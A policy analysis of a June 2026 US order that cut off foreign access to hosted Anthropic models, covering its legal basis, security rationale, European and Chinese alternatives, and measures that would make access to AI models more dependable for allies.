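In June the United States ended the use of two hosted models within hours. When a supplier cuts off a reactor's owner, the owner still has the fuel in the core, but Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable to run. They kept the answers the model had already given them and the software they had built around it, and had to connect that software to an older model or to another company's. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. But they had had it for only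 three days, so few can have come to depend on it. The same order a year after a model's release could do much more harm.

The order also stopped a company that wanted to keep supplying its customers. A foreign ministry could trust Anthropic, have a well-written contract, and still lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. The company's relations with the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Foreign customers could not check this, because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes, the government did not publish the order or its evidence.

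The government's legal power to do this is still disputed. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information move to a foreigner. With hosted access, the model's weights do not move. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. The June order treated such use as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department clear authority over remote access. Foreign governments would be unwise to count on the lawsuit, since Congress could pass the bill even if the customer won.

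There is a good security case for keeping the power to withdraw access. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. When that happens, every hour of continued access will matter, and officials may not have time to establish who is using the model for what. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test. It was therefore reasonable to want time to repair them. The shutdown also shows why hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable, add a filter and restore access, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

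This argument supports a short emergency stop much better than it supports keeping allies waiting for months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in early June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the British institute, estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind the leading ones. Counting from April, open models would match Mythos Preview between September and November. ENISA got its first look at a Mythos model on 10 September, so it may have had almost no head start over attackers using open models, whereas Anthropic's first partners had about five months. The delay also hurts American security, because Americans and Europeans run much of the same software, and a flaw that a European team finds and reports gets fixed for both.

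### Building models elsewhere

European politicians concluded that depending on American AI was risky. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Before the NATO summit in July, European governments were demanding access to the American models while building their own defence AI. Doing both makes sense, because a government with a tolerable alternative can bargain better for access.

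Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, want mid-sized economies to go further and build frontier models together. They argue that a country like Sweden must now either adopt foreign AI and accept that another government may restrict it, or use less AI and fall behind. A partnership could start with a few countries and pool their chips, electricity, researchers and data. Sweden, for example, might contribute low-carbon power and finance, while another member contributed more computing. Members would be certain of access to the models they built. They would also decide how to train them, which a promise of access from Washington would not allow.

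Computing power is the main obstacle. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. Several companies share the American total, so a European project might come closer to matching one of them than that ratio suggests, but only by taking chips from most other European users. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, would let members combine their chips, but nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for doing this work at the scale of the largest frontier models. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies, so the US government would keep some leverage over it.

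Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a new frontier developer might not make AI safer. They hope that a group of democratic governments would feel less commercial pressure to rush than private companies do. But governments that had paid for a model because they feared falling behind might rush just as much.

The European responses are mostly plans so far. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several of them. The table compares these with regional models that were already under way.

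| Response | Who is behind it | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier model | Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey | A proposal, with no founding members or budget |
| European Technological Sovereignty Package | European Commission | A strategy and a proposed law to expand computing |
| "Fully sovereign" British frontier model | BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others | An announced plan to design one |
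| Regional models such as Latam-GPT and SEA-LION | Institutions in Latin America and Southeast Asia | Projects under way, below the frontier |

The order can't have been the main cause of most of this. Latam-GPT dates from February at the latest, and the Commission could hardly have prepared a legislative package in a few days. The order gave supporters of these plans a better argument, but funding for a frontier model would be a stronger sign that governments had acted on it.

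### Chinese models as another source of supply

Downloading a model is a much cheaper way for a government to get one that Washington can't switch off. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme has built on them. The Chinese company Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to make such offers more attractive, especially in developing countries.

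Downloadable Chinese models could let AI users carry on without American consent, as French fuel did for India's Tarapur power station. They may be more reliable than the French fuel, because India still needed new deliveries, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its user falls out with China. But users have to wait for Chinese developers to publish each improvement, and those developers could stop publishing their best models.

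Here too, most of the choices came before June, so they aren't evidence that the order drove customers to China, though they show that many had alternatives. An open model is a weaker substitute for Mythos when the user is an agency like ENISA, which wanted Mythos because it was ahead of what attackers could get. But a six-month-old model is usually good enough for translating documents or answering citizens' questions.

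### How to make access more dependable

A supplier can reassure its customers only by making it harder for itself to cut them off. Some ways of doing this require the supplier to give up more control than others.

| Measure | What the recipient gains | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to switch to another model | An immediate stop, except in emergencies |
| Published criteria and appeals | A way to predict and challenge an order | Freedom to cut access for undisclosed reasons |
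| Contract with the company | Compensation, or help from the company in court | Money, but almost no government control |
| Agreement between governments | A promise from those who can order a cut-off | Some freedom to change policy |
| Reserved capacity | Protection from shortages | The chance to sell that capacity to others |
| Local hosting | Continued use until the supplier's keys expire | Sole physical custody of the weights, and perhaps an immediate stop |

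The Atlantic Council article has the most detailed plan for the first two. The Commerce Department would publish which abilities trigger a review, when a fixable bug becomes a national emergency, how long the notice period is, and how to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

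The requirement for a written finding would have made the most difference in June, because officials would have had to explain why Amazon's bypass was dangerous when other models could do the same things. The 30-day limit would not have mattered, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. The plan is designed mainly to protect American companies and the American public. A foreign government would benefit from the published criteria, but it has no vote in Congress and would probably need its own right of appeal.

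Advance notice is the hardest of these to grant. If Washington had given a week's warning in June and the bypass had been serious, attackers would have had a week to exploit it. An agreement could require notice except in emergencies, but then the supplier would decide what counts as an emergency. A time limit on the exception would be more useful to the recipient. The immediate shutdown of 12 June would still have been allowed, but officials would then have had to justify each further week.

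Contracts offer only limited protection against a government order to cut off access. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise is worth having, and a judge can sometimes block an order within days, but Microsoft would normally have to obey until the court ruled. Reserving computing capacity doesn't protect against an order if an American company owns the computers. A promise from the US government would be better than either, but the Tarapur agreement was such a promise, and Congress changed the conditions 15 years into it.

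Local hosting could protect a recipient even if the promise fails. If the supplier issued decryption keys that lasted 90 days, for example, the recipient could keep using the model after a cut-off until the keys expired, giving it up to three months to negotiate or find a replacement. But the supplier could no longer stop misuse immediately, and would have to rely on the building's security to stop a government that decided to keep the model. The supplier could offer local hosting for ordinary public services and keep models like Mythos on its own computers.

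As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have given any foreign government a binding promise of access to its frontier models. The smallest commitment would be to promise allies that it would never cut off a hosted model more than a year after its release. If open models remain six or seven months behind, allies could by then download something comparable, so the United States would give up very little. The promise would keep hospitals and ministries running, but it wouldn't have helped ENISA, which needed the newest model.
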